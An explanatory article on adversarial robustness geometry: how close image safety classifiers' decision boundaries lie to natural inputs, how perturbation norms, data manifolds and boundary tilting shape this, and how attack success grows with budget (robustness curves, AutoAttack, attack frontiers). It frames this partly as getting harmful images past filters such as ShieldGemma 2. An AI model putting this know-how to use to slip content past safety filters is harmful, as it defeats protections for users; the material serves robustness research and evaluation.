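# How close safety classifiers' decision boundaries lie to natural inputs, and what this predicts about attack budgets

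## What are decision boundaries, data manifolds and attack budgets?

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that labels content as harmful or harmless so that a service can block, flag or filter it. Small, deliberate changes to a picture or text can flip the label. In the space of all possible inputs, a surface separates those the classifier labels harmful from those it labels harmless. Several geometric theories attribute the classifier's weakness to this surface lying very close to ordinary pictures and sentences. If they are right, experiments should show that an attacker who can change an input only slightly already succeeds on almost every input, and that allowing larger changes adds almost nothing.

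### A filter with a threshold

*ShieldGemma 2* (Google's ShieldGemma Team, 2025) describes a filter of this kind for images. The model receives a picture and a written policy, such as a ban on gore, and answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the picture violates the policy. The filter turns the likelihoods of the two answers into a score between 0 and 1, and the service blocks pictures that score above a threshold the operator chooses. A children's app might block pictures that score above 0.3, and a news archive only those above 0.9.

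To measure distances, we have to treat an image as a point. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, and any edit to the image moves the point.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the label changes. For a classifier that gives a picture x a score s(x) and applies a threshold t, these are the pictures with s(x) = t. For classifiers with many classes, *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary between classes i and j as the set of inputs to which the network assigns equal scores for i and j. For ShieldGemma 2 at a threshold of 0.5, the boundary is the set of pictures for which "Yes" and "No" are equally likely.

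The boundary distance of a picture is the size of the smallest change that alters its label. It depends on both the model and the threshold t. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 shrinks the blocked region, which moves the boundary closer to harmful pictures that the filter still blocks and further from pictures that already passed.

### Adversarial examples

Spam filters met a version of the problem by 2004, when senders got past simple filters by adding innocuous words to their messages. For deep neural networks the finding came from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who coined the term "adversarial example" for an input that someone has altered slightly, and on purpose, so that the classifier gets it wrong. They posed the search as an optimisation problem. For an image x and a wrong label l, find the change r that

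minimises ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1,

where f is the classifier and ‖r‖₂ is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change. For a harmful picture in a two-label filter, l can only be "harmless".

Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network. Szegedy and colleagues approximated it by minimising a weighted sum of the size of the change and how far the network was from giving the label l. They searched for the weighting at which the label just flipped. For every network and every sample they tried, they found a misclassified image that was hard to tell from the original. On AlexNet, then the leading classifier for ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), the root-mean-square change per pixel value averaged 0.0065 over 64 images, which is less than two steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale.

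A search like this, called a minimum-norm attack, gives an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. The label must change somewhere on the straight line from the original image to the altered one, so the boundary is at least that close. It may be closer, because the search can miss a shorter route. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) credits several earlier papers with inferring from nearby adversarial examples that the boundary is also nearby.

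### Epsilon and the two norms

Most experiments fix in advance the largest change an attacker may make, called the perturbation budget and written ε (epsilon). *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) defines a classifier as robust at x with radius ε if it gives every point within distance ε of x the same label as x.

Measuring distance requires a norm, which is a rule for the size of a change. Two norms are the most common in the literature. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, however many coordinates change. An L-infinity budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, lets the attacker shift every value in the image by up to eight brightness steps.

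Numbers in the two norms look very different for the same image. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, point out that the set of points within L-infinity distance ε is a hypercube with sides of length 2ε. In d dimensions its corners lie at Euclidean distance ε√d from the centre, which gives

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞

for any change δ. With 150,528 coordinates √d is about 388, so an L-infinity budget of 0.01 allows an L2 change of up to about 3.9. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 coordinates and √d is about 55; there a budget of 8/255 allows an L2 change of up to about 1.74. The L-infinity budget is three times larger on the small image and the L2 reach is less than half.

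The conversion gives a ceiling and works in only one direction. An L2 budget of 3.9 allows a shift of 0.01 in all 150,528 values, but it also allows fifteen values to change from 0 to 1 while the rest stay the same, which an L-infinity budget of 0.01 rules out. A boundary can also be far away in one norm without being far away in the other. For two classes on concentric spheres, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that the boundary with the greatest L-infinity distance from both classes is closer to them in L2 than the best L2 boundary, by a factor that grows like √d. A distance is almost useless for comparison unless the norm and image size are reported with it.

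### The data manifold

The geometric theories also depend on where natural inputs lie. Almost every point in the 150,528-dimensional space looks like static rather than a recognisable scene. A manifold is a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional analogue, and the manifold hypothesis holds that natural data lie on or near a manifold of far lower dimension than the space around it.

A widely used set of 698 pictures of a sculpted face is a simple example of a data manifold. Each picture has 64 by 64 pixels, or 4,096 coordinates, but only three things varied between shots: the camera position in two directions, and the light. Three numbers should therefore be enough to identify a picture, and the pictures should lie on a three-dimensional manifold. Its codimension, the dimension of the input space minus that of the manifold, is 4,093. A change equivalent to moving the camera or the light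 keeps a picture on the manifold. Faint pixel noise that no camera would record takes it off, and far more directions lead off the manifold than along it.

In Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's setup, the attacker may start from any point on the manifold and move it by up to ε, so a robust classifier has to be correct throughout a tube of radius ε around the manifold. Codimension matters for attacks because this tube has as many dimensions as the whole space, even if the manifold has only three.

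For natural photographs, nobody knows the parameters that generate the images, and the manifold hypothesis remains unproven. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2013) gives an algorithm that takes random samples and decides whether a manifold of a given dimension, with limits on its volume and on how sharply it bends, passes within a small average squared distance of the data. The number of samples needed does not depend on the dimension of the surrounding space, but for a given volume and bending limit, the paper's bound on that number grows exponentially with the dimension of the manifold.

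Researchers who work with real images mostly estimate the dimension instead, from how quickly the distances to a point's nearest neighbours grow. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated between 26 and 43 dimensions for ImageNet images with 150,528 coordinates each, and between 13 and 26 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes. When they tested the method on artificial images from a generator with ten free inputs, the estimate settled near ten. They still call the hypothesis "controversial", and Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, write that its validity "remains debated".

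Estimates of intrinsic dimension are unreliable. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) reports results from eight methods on images of the handwritten digit 1 from MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images. Seven methods gave values from about 8 to 15, and the eighth gave 85. Even for the sculpted face, whose dimension should be three, the estimates ranged from 3.5 to 26. Schulte and Rügamer show that two common estimators give values that are too low when the true dimension is high, and that the shortfall grows with the dimension.

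Uncertainty about the dimension hardly affects the codimension. If the true dimension of ImageNet were 4,000, nearly a hundred times the highest estimate of Pope and colleagues, the codimension would still exceed 146,000. The geometric theories are more vulnerable to the possibility that natural images don't lie near a smooth surface.

*Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) replaces the single manifold with several disconnected ones, whose dimensions may differ. This refinement suits classifiers rather well. If harmful and harmless pictures occupied separate manifolds, a boundary could run through the empty space between them, and one could ask how close it lies to either manifold.

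### Close compared with what?

An L2 distance of 2 is neither large nor small until one has something to hold it against.

The gap between natural images of different classes is the most obvious candidate. Yang and colleagues measured it on four datasets by finding the L-infinity distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label. The table lists the smallest gap in each dataset and the budget usually allowed in attack experiments. SVHN consists of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet's classes.

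| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Smallest gap between classes | Gap divided by ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 |

The figures leave out a handful of duplicates and very noisy images. On CIFAR-10, a boundary could in principle stay 0.106 away from every training image, which is half the smallest gap between classes and more than three times the usual budget of 0.031. If a trained classifier changes its label within that budget, the reason is not that training images from different classes are too close together.

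It is less clear whether the same holds for harm labels, because harm depends on a policy, while digits and dogs have fairly clear labels. When the ShieldGemma Team relabelled part of UnsafeBench, a public collection of unsafe images, under its own policies, the number of harmful examples fell sharply. Two operators' policies can give the same picture different labels, and a dataset that labelled it under both would have a gap of zero between harmful and harmless examples.

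Another standard is the smallest change a person notices. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) notes that the early adversarial examples on ImageNet were indistinguishable from the originals to the human eye. Paiton and colleagues looked for many mutually perpendicular directions in which the boundary lies near an image, and ordered them from nearest to furthest. The changes became noticeable only beyond the fiftieth direction for a normally trained network, and at about the twentieth for a network trained on adversarial examples. These observations describe how the images look and do not give a measured threshold of human vision. The standard is also stricter than a safety filter needs, because someone trying to get a violent image through may not care if it looks a little grainy, as long as the violent content is still there.

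A decision boundary can be very close to an input in a few directions but far away in a typical one. Szegedy and colleagues found that changes with a root mean square of about 0.06 per pixel, tailored to the network, were enough to reduce small MNIST networks to 0% accuracy. Random Gaussian noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in two of those networks. At a noise level of 1.0, about sixteen times the size of the tailored changes, a person could hardly read the digits, but accuracy was still 51%.

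### Two questions and two budgets

Is the boundary close to natural inputs, by these standards, in the classifiers that people use? If so, does attack success rise steeply and then level off at a small ε? It may not, because the average distance can be small while a sizeable minority of inputs lies much further from the boundary. Attacks on that minority would succeed more often as ε grew. The robustness curve, which plots accuracy under attack against ε, shows this spread of distances.

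Epsilon limits how far the altered input may lie from the original, and the query budget limits how many times an attacker may run the model during the search. An attacker who holds the model's weights can compute at each step which small change lowers the harm score fastest. One who sees only "blocked" or "passed" needs many more queries, even though the boundary is at the same distance. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would hardly ever hit, and a boundary of that shape can be very close and still take many queries to find. If an attack fails after a thousand queries at ε = 8/255, there may be no label change within that radius, or the attack may have run out of queries before finding one.

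## How does distance to the boundary set attack success at each budget?

Imagine an attacker who finds a label-changing edit whenever one exists within the budget. A picture whose boundary distance is 0.7 then survives every budget below 0.7 and falls to every budget of 0.7 or more. Once we know the distance, nothing else about the picture or the classifier affects the outcome. If r(x) is the boundary distance of an input x, the success rate of this perfect attacker at budget ε is

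S(ε) = the share of inputs with r(x) ≤ ε.

Statisticians call this function the cumulative distribution of the distances. In *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) proposed plotting the whole function instead of choosing one ε. They defined two curves, which differ in how they treat pictures the classifier already gets wrong. The robustness curve counts such a picture as an error from ε = 0 onwards, while the margin curve counts only changes of label and so starts at zero. Both curves rise with ε. Robust accuracy, which most later work plots, is one minus the robustness curve.

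S reaches 50% when the budget equals the median boundary distance, and 95% when it equals the 95th percentile. The curve is steep where many inputs have a boundary distance close to ε and flat where almost none do. Attack success can therefore approach 100% at a small budget only if nearly all the distances are small.

### Averages and tails

A small average distance to the boundary is not enough to determine attack success at a given budget. The table shows how often a perfect attacker succeeds against three hypothetical filters, each with an average boundary distance of exactly 1.

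| Boundary distances | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 | Budget for 95% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0.8 to 1.2 | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.18 |
| Exponential: many short, a few long | 39% | 63% | 86% | 99% | over 99.9% | 3.0 |
| 90% of pictures at 0.2, 10% at 8.2 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 100% | 8.2 |

In the bottom row, success levels off at a fifth of the average distance, but at only 90%, because one picture in ten sits forty times further from the boundary than the rest. An experimenter who stopped at ε = 5 would see the plateau but not how far away the remaining pictures are.

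If we know only the average distance m, we can conclude by Markov's inequality that the success rate S(ε) at budget ε is at least 1 − m/ε, but nothing stronger. If the average is 1, an attacker needs a budget of 20 to be sure of 95% success.

In real classifiers, attack success can rise steeply or slowly with budget. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, attacked small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. With ordinary training, the error rate was 60% at an L-infinity budget of 1/255 (one step of brightness), 99% at 4/255 and 100% at 8/255. These figures include images that the network got wrong without any attack.

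Adversarial training, which means training on correctly labelled inputs that have been perturbed to cause errors, gave 38%, 68% and 92% at the same budgets. A network trained with a "robust loss" gave 43%, 57% and 73%. It looks worse than the adversarially trained network at 1/255 and much better at 8/255, because more of its images lie far from the boundary. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two separate sets of budgets, someone can construct data and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other is more robust at every budget in the second.

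They also found a bend in the curves of two defended networks, one for MNIST digits and one for pictures of clothing, at roughly the budget of 0.1 that the training had targeted. The training may have pushed the boundary just past that budget and no further. A score at that budget alone would look good but wouldn't reveal this.

### A linear filter with 150,528 weights

For a linear classifier we can calculate the distances exactly. Suppose a filter computes a weighted sum of pixel values, f(x) = w·x + b, and blocks a picture when f(x) is positive. An edit δ changes the score by w·δ. Under an L-infinity budget ε, the attacker lowers the score fastest by moving every value by ε against the sign of its weight. The total drop is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is the L1 norm ‖w‖₁. Under an L2 budget the best edit points straight at the boundary, along −w, and the drop is ε‖w‖₂.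 The label changes when the drop equals the score, so

L-infinity distance = |f(x)| / ‖w‖₁
L2 distance = |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂.

Take a 224 by 224 colour image and let each of the 150,528 weights be +1 or −1. Say the picture is blocked with a margin of 500. Then ‖w‖₁ is 150,528, and the L-infinity distance is 500/150,528, or about 0.0033. That is less than one step on the 256-level brightness scale. The L2 distance is 500/388, or about 1.29. (Both figures ignore pixels that are already at 0 or 1 and cannot move further.)

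Random noise that shifts each value up or down by 0.01 moves it three times as far as the attacker needed to, but most of the effects on the score cancel. The sum of 150,528 random terms of size 0.01 has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √150,528, or about 3.9, which is less than 1% of the 500 margin. If the signs of the shifts had all matched those of the weights, the score would have moved by 1,505.

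An aligned change moves the score ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ times as far as a typical random change of the same size. This ratio is largest, at √d for d coordinates, when all the weights have the same size, as they do here. If the score depended on only one pixel value, the ratio would be 1, and changing the other 150,527 would not help the attacker. High dimension helps an attacker against this kind of filter only to the extent that the score depends on many coordinates.

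For a linear filter, a picture's distance to the boundary is proportional to its score, so the attack success curve is the cumulative distribution of scores with the horizontal axis rescaled. If blocked pictures had scores spread evenly between 0 and 500, success would rise in a straight line to 100% at ε = 0.0033. If one picture in twenty were instead blocked with much higher confidence, at a score of 5,000, success would stay at 95% from ε = 0.0033 until ε = 0.033.

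Göpfert and colleagues point out that changing the norm only stretches or squeezes a linear classifier's attack-success curve, but it can change the curve's shape when the decision boundary is curved. They place points around a parabolic boundary so that every point lies at L2 distance 1 from it. The L2 curve jumps from 0% to 100% at ε = 1, while the L-infinity curve for the same points and boundary climbs in steps, so early saturation in one norm does not guarantee it in another.

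### Why random noise needs a far larger budget

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) showed in *Robustness of classifiers* that the gap between random and adversarial changes carries over from linear classifiers to deep networks if the boundary is flat enough. A random direction in d dimensions has a component of only about 1/√d along the shortest route to the boundary, so a random change has to be about √d · r(x) long to cover a distance r(x) along that route. For ImageNet-sized pictures, √d is close to 400.

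Their result also covers an attacker who may search freely, but only within a random subspace of m dimensions. This attacker needs a change of about

√(d/m) · r(x).

If the attacker can control 1% of the dimensions, the factor falls from about 400 to 10. Noise that is almost entirely random but slightly under an attacker's control can therefore be nearly as dangerous as a full attack. If the law held exactly for every picture, the restricted attacker's success curve would be the perfect attacker's curve stretched horizontally by √(d/m), so it would also saturate, but at a larger budget.

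The law depends on how sharply the boundary bends. At each point of the boundary, Fawzi and colleagues take the largest ball that touches the boundary there while staying inside one class's region, and they do the same on the other side. The radius of the smallest such ball, over the whole boundary between two classes, is q, and the curvature is κ = 1/q. A flat boundary has κ = 0. Their proof requires

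κ ≤ (0.2 / (ζ · r(x))) · (m/d),

where ζ is a factor close to 1 once m is in the hundreds. For a picture at distance 1 and an attacker with 1% of the dimensions, the boundary may not bend more sharply than a sphere of radius 500 or so. In other words, it has to look almost flat over the distance that the restricted attacker travels, which is much further than the shortest route.

They tested the law on four networks, two small ones for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and two larger ones for ImageNet. For subspaces with between a quarter and a hundredth of all dimensions, the measured distance averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted one. Instead of measuring κ, which is hard to estimate in high dimensions, they plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundary. These looked close to flat except at corners where the regions of different classes met. The predictions were accurate for subspaces of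 this size, but the theory's bounds are much wider for a single random direction (m = 1).

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared random and adversarial changes to images in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. For each image, they found an adversarial change, then drew 2,000 random changes from a ball whose radius was a multiple of the adversarial change's L2 length. Against networks trained to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart, the attack worked on about 90% of test images. The figures below are the share of those vulnerable images for which at least one of the random changes altered the label.

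| Radius of the ball, compared with the adversarial change | CIFAR-10, pairs of classes | ImageNet, ResNet50 | ImageNet, VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.17% | – | – |
| 5 times | 2.57% | – | – |
| 10 times | 40.57% | 2.5% | 1.4% |

Random changes do far less damage than the attack, and the gap is wider on the larger ImageNet pictures, as the square-root law predicts, but the sizes of the gaps fit the law less well. If the CIFAR-10 boundary were flat and as far away as the attack suggested, a random change from the ball of ten times the radius would cross it only by landing more than five standard deviations towards it. Two thousand tries should then succeed on roughly 0.003% of images, but they succeeded on 41%. Either the attack overestimated many of the distances, which is plausible because it searched along a gradient-based direction that need not be the shortest, or the boundary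 bends towards the images in other directions.

*Robustness of classifiers* cannot settle which, because it concerns different networks and a different search. But the discrepancy is a reason to be cautious about converting noise results into distances. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) notes that, in general, two inputs at the same distance from a curved boundary can differ in their robustness to random perturbations.

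### Distance from an error rate

With a flat boundary, a test with random noise is enough to calculate the distance. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value of a picture x, and let μ be the fraction of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. Only the component of the noise that points towards the boundary matters, and that component is a single Gaussian variable with standard deviation σ. An error occurs when it exceeds r(x), so μ = Φ(−r(x)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. Solving for the distance gives

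r(x) = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

In an example from *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), a classifier with a 1% error rate under noise with σ = 0.1 has its decision boundary at L2 distance 0.23. The formula for this distance does not include the dimension d, but the length of the noise depends on d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so a typical noise vector has length 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.54. The boundary is therefore more than twenty times closer to the image than a typical noisy copy is.

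Ford and colleagues then tested real networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, some trained normally and others trained on noisy or adversarial images. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors and searched for the nearest adversarial example within an L2 distance of 1. For most images, the distance to that example was close to what a flat boundary would predict from the noise level. They conclude that it is unsurprising that adversarial examples are so close, given how often the same networks fail under noise.

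An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most from the line, with larger distances than its noise errors implied. The relation did not hold at all for an adversarially trained MNIST network, which resisted small adversarial changes better than an ordinary network but was no more robust to noise. Individual images can also deviate. For a photograph of a panda, the flat model predicted a distance of 0.246 to the boundary with "miniature poodle", but the search found a poodle label at 0.189. The same photograph was labelled "indri", a kind of lemur, at a distance of only 0.024.

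When noise produces no errors, the formula gives only a lower bound on the distance. Suppose a filter makes no errors on 1,000 noisy copies of a picture at σ = 0.1. If we take this to mean an error rate below 0.1%, a flat boundary must be more than 0.31 away, but it could be at 0.4 or at 40. The boundary of the linear filter above is at an L2 distance of 1.29, which is almost 13 standard deviations at σ = 0.1, so no feasible number of trials would produce an error. A safety filter's good record on noisy photographs is therefore weak evidence that its boundary is far away.

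Sutton and colleagues prove a stricter version of this for a flat boundary. If the distance to the boundary and the total length of the random change stay fixed as the dimension grows, the chance of crossing it shrinks exponentially. In the formula, however, σ applies to each coordinate, so the noise's total length grows with √d and the error rate stays the same.

### Attacks measure only part of the curve

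The perfect attacker does not exist. For each picture a real attack returns some distance r̂(x) that is at least as large as r(x), or it returns nothing. If we draw the success curve from these distances, it can lie below the true curve but never above it:

share with r̂(x) ≤ ε ≤ share with r(x) ≤ ε.

Attack success that saturates at a small budget is stronger evidence about distance than success that climbs slowly. If an attack succeeds on 99% of pictures at ε = 4/255, the boundary lies within that distance of those pictures, however crude the attack. If success climbs slowly as the budget grows, many pictures may be far from the boundary, or the attack may be searching poorly. Exact distances would resolve this ambiguity, but Ford and colleagues note that computing them means solving an NP-hard problem for each test image.

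*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed how large the error from weak attacks can be. The usual attack at a fixed budget was projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the image a small step in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss and returns it to the allowed region if it has left. This attack was ineffective on one defended CIFAR-10 classifier because the network was so confident that almost every entry of the gradient rounded to zero. This is a case of gradient masking, where misleading gradients make a model look more robust than it is. Dividing the network's outputs by a constant, which changes neither its labels nor its decision boundary, gave a much more accurate measurement of its robustness.

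Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines four attacks so that one may succeed where another fails. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size. The third uses gradients in a different way, and the fourth, Square Attack, needs only the classifier's outputs. A picture counts as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases. For 13 of the models, the drop exceeded 10%. They call AutoAttack a minimal test for new defences rather than the ultimate attack.

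AutoAttack became the standard for public rankings of defences, but it measures robust accuracy at a single ε, which is one point on the curve of accuracy against attack budget.

### Adversarial Frontiers

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, published in July 2026, set out to measure the whole curve. For a set of N labelled inputs they define it as

ρ(ε) = (1/N) · (number of inputs with r(x) > ε),

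which is robust accuracy at every budget. An image that the model already gets wrong has distance zero and never counts. Since r(x) is out of reach, they substitute the smallest change that any of several minimum-norm attacks can find. The pool has seven attacks, which they also run from random starting points and towards particular wrong labels. They call the curve that results from the best distance for each image the attack frontier. It is still only an upper bound on the true curve, but no attack in the pool can beat it.

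Running every attack on every image takes a lot of computation, so a greedy procedure selects a combination that needs less. It starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds queries where they improve the estimate most per query. It stops at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image, and each larger tier extends the previous one. A query here is one forward or backward pass through the network. Backward passes require the model's weights, so these budgets do not apply to an attacker without them.

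The team tested 30 defended classifiers, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, on 1,000 images each. They used 17 to choose the combinations and held back 13 to check them. For comparison, they ran AutoAttack at ten budgets and joined the points into a curve. At 12,000 queries, their combination was at least as close to the frontier as AutoAttack on all 13 held-out models in the L1 norm, 12 in L2 and 10 in L-infinity.

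The results are closer at AutoAttack's own reference budget. In L-infinity, the new combination matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 of the 13 models, but the average difference was just 0.2 percentage points. The extra search made more difference in L2, where one ImageNet model had a robust accuracy at ε = 3.0 of 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the new attacks. Nearly a quarter of the images that had appeared robust under AutoAttack could therefore be attacked within the budget.

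Rankings of defences depended heavily on the attack budget, ε. When Scionis and colleagues recomputed AutoAttack's ranking at different L2 budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places. In L-infinity, all 10 ImageNet models moved by at least two. For example, at the usual L2 budget of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 model trained against L-infinity changes kept 70.3% robust accuracy, while one trained against L1, L2 and L-infinity changes together kept 58.9%. At some larger budget the second model overtakes the first, because more of its images lie far from the boundary.

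To rank models without choosing an ε, the study compares the areas under their curves. Each model's score is its area divided by that of a hypothetical model whose distance for every image is the largest any tested model achieved. The two CIFAR-10 models score 59.5% and 60.4%, and the model that trailed at ε = 0.5 has the higher score.

The area under ρ(ε) is the average distance to the boundary, so this score ranks models by that average. It avoids the need to choose an arbitrary budget, but it would give the three imaginary filters the same score. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area does not show whether a model is stronger against small or large changes, and they recommend looking at the curves as well.

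Every attack in their pool relies on gradients, so they warn that the measurements are not faithful for defences that hide or distort their gradients or contain parts without usable gradients. All seven attacks could fail together against such a defence, and the curve would then show a long tail of images that appear far from the boundary but may not be.

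## Why might training leave the boundary close to the data?

The classes of CIFAR-10 are far enough apart for a boundary to stay well clear of every training image, yet the ordinarily trained networks that Risse and colleagues attacked failed almost completely at a small budget. Part of the reason is that the usual training objective measures how confidently the network gives the training images their correct labels, not how far those images are from the boundary. A network can become more confident by making its score change more steeply, without moving the boundary.

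Ordinary training does not penalise a boundary for being close to the data, but this does not explain why the boundary ends up there. There are three possible geometric explanations, and a rival one in which an attack's small changes alter patterns that really do predict the label.

### Boundary tilting

A classifier can separate two classes of images almost perfectly even when a tiny change to any image would make the classifier put it in the other class. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, explain this by noting that natural images fill only a thin part of the input space. The boundary separates the classes within that part, but it also extends outside it, where it can tilt towards the data.

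Take pictures with only two coordinates, x and z. Harmless pictures have x = −1, harmful ones have x = 1, and z varies only slightly in both classes, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01. A filter blocks a picture when

x cos θ + z sin θ > 0.

When the tilt angle θ is 0, the boundary is a vertical line halfway between the classes. As θ increases, the line rotates until it lies almost flat along the data. A harmful picture at (1, 0) is at distance cos θ from the line.

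| Tilt θ | Boundary distance of the picture at (1, 0) | Pictures with the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0% |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0% |
| 84.3° | 0.10 | practically 0% |
| 89.4° | 0.01 | 16% |

At 84.3° the filter still labels almost every picture correctly, but the boundary is ten times closer than before. The shortest change that gets the harmful picture past the filter moves it from (1, 0) to about (0.99, −0.10). Nearly all of the change is in z, where pictures hardly differ, and the picture keeps 99% of the coordinate that made it harmful. If the line tilts much further, natural variation in z moves pictures across the line, and accuracy falls.

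If z did not vary, tilting the boundary would never change a label. It would multiply every distance to the boundary by cos θ, so attack success could saturate at a tiny budget, but the curve of attack success against budget would keep the same shape.

Tanay and Griffin also calculate how many labels change when the data do vary a little along z. For normally distributed data with variances v_x and v_z, tilting from θ₁ to θ₂ changes a share of the labels equal to

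(1/π) · [arctan(√(v_z/v_x) · tan θ₂) − arctan(√(v_z/v_x) · tan θ₁)].

If v_z is a millionth of v_x, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes 0.2% of labels but reduces the typical distance from an input to the boundary to about 16% of its original value.

They attribute the tilt to overfitting. A few awkward training images may happen to differ from the other class in some direction of low variance, and tilting the boundary along that direction classifies them correctly. To test this, they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 3s from 7s at seven strengths of regularisation, which here penalises large weights. They measured tilt relative to the boundary midway between the average 3 and the average 7. The tilt was about 4° with the strongest regularisation and 83° with the weakest. At 83°, the average digit is roughly an eighth as far from the boundary as at 4°. Test error was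 lowest at an intermediate strength. With weaker regularisation, training errors almost vanished, but test errors rose and the weights shifted towards directions in which digits vary little.

Tanay and Griffin produced an extreme case by rescaling the data so that all its main directions of variation had equal variance, then training a linear classifier on it. The classifier's test error was only 1.5%, but changes of about 10⁻¹⁸ to the inputs were enough to alter its labels.

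The mathematics covers only linear classifiers, but the boundaries of deep networks can bend, as Paiton and colleagues also discuss. Tanay and Griffin extend their account to deep networks by analogy, because the changes that fool deep networks and overfitted linear classifiers both look like faint, fine-grained noise. They present this as a hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody knew how to regularise deep networks well enough to remove the problem. Their digit classifiers also never tilted along directions in which the training digits did not vary at all, because such a tilt cannot help to fit those digits. If a deep network's boundary is close in those directions too, something else must be the cause.

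### Unconstrained space around the manifold

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell focus on the directions that lead off the data manifold. A classifier can correctly classify every point on the manifold and still misclassify much of the surrounding tube of radius ε.

Their sampling argument shows how little of the tube a training set can pin down. Suppose training somehow guarantees correct labels within distance ε of each of N training points. The balls around these points cover at most a fraction

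[π^(k/2) · Γ((d−k)/2 + 1) / Γ(d/2 + 1)] · N·ε^k / V

of the tube. Here d is the dimension of the input space, k is the dimension of the manifold, V is its k-dimensional volume, and Γ extends the factorial to fractions. For a fixed training set, the fraction shrinks towards zero as the codimension d − k grows.

One of their artificial datasets consists of two parallel 20-by-20 squares, 2 apart. They placed 450 training points on a grid so that every point of the squares was within 1 of a training point, which means that at ε = 1 the balls cover both squares completely. But with k = 2 and V = 800 the formula gives about 3.5/d, so the same balls cover at most 3.5% of the tube in 100 dimensions and 0.7% in 500. Even with 6,498 training points, the balls cover at most about 10% of the tube in 500 dimensions.

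The account predicts that boundaries will move closer to the data as codimension rises, and their experiments showed this. They trained networks on two concentric circles and raised the codimension by adding coordinates in which the data did not vary. The more coordinates they added, the less accurate the networks were under attack. On the squares, they used adversarial training with a budget of 1. Attacks with smaller budgets still succeeded, and the budget needed shrank as the codimension grew.

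Codimension cannot be the whole explanation, though, because some classifiers are robust despite it. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point, correctly labelled almost all the adversarial examples that had fooled the circle networks. This is weak evidence, since the attack had targeted the networks, and on MNIST an attack designed for nearest neighbours did fool such a classifier. But Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier labels the whole tube correctly if every point of the manifold has a training point within 2(r − ε), where r is half the distance between the classes. A method that guarantees correct labels only within r of each training point needs a training point within r − ε. For flat manifolds like the squares, such a method needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many training points. At k = 26, the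 low end of the estimates for ImageNet by Pope and colleagues, that is at least 8,192 times as many.

High codimension gives the boundary many directions in which to come close, but whether it does so depends on how the classifier learns.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured the direction of adversarial changes on the circles and found that nearly all of them pointed almost straight off the manifold. The table compares their results with the share expected for random directions, which follows from the geometry.

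| Codimension | Adversarial changes within 10° of perpendicular | Random changes within 10° of perpendicular |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
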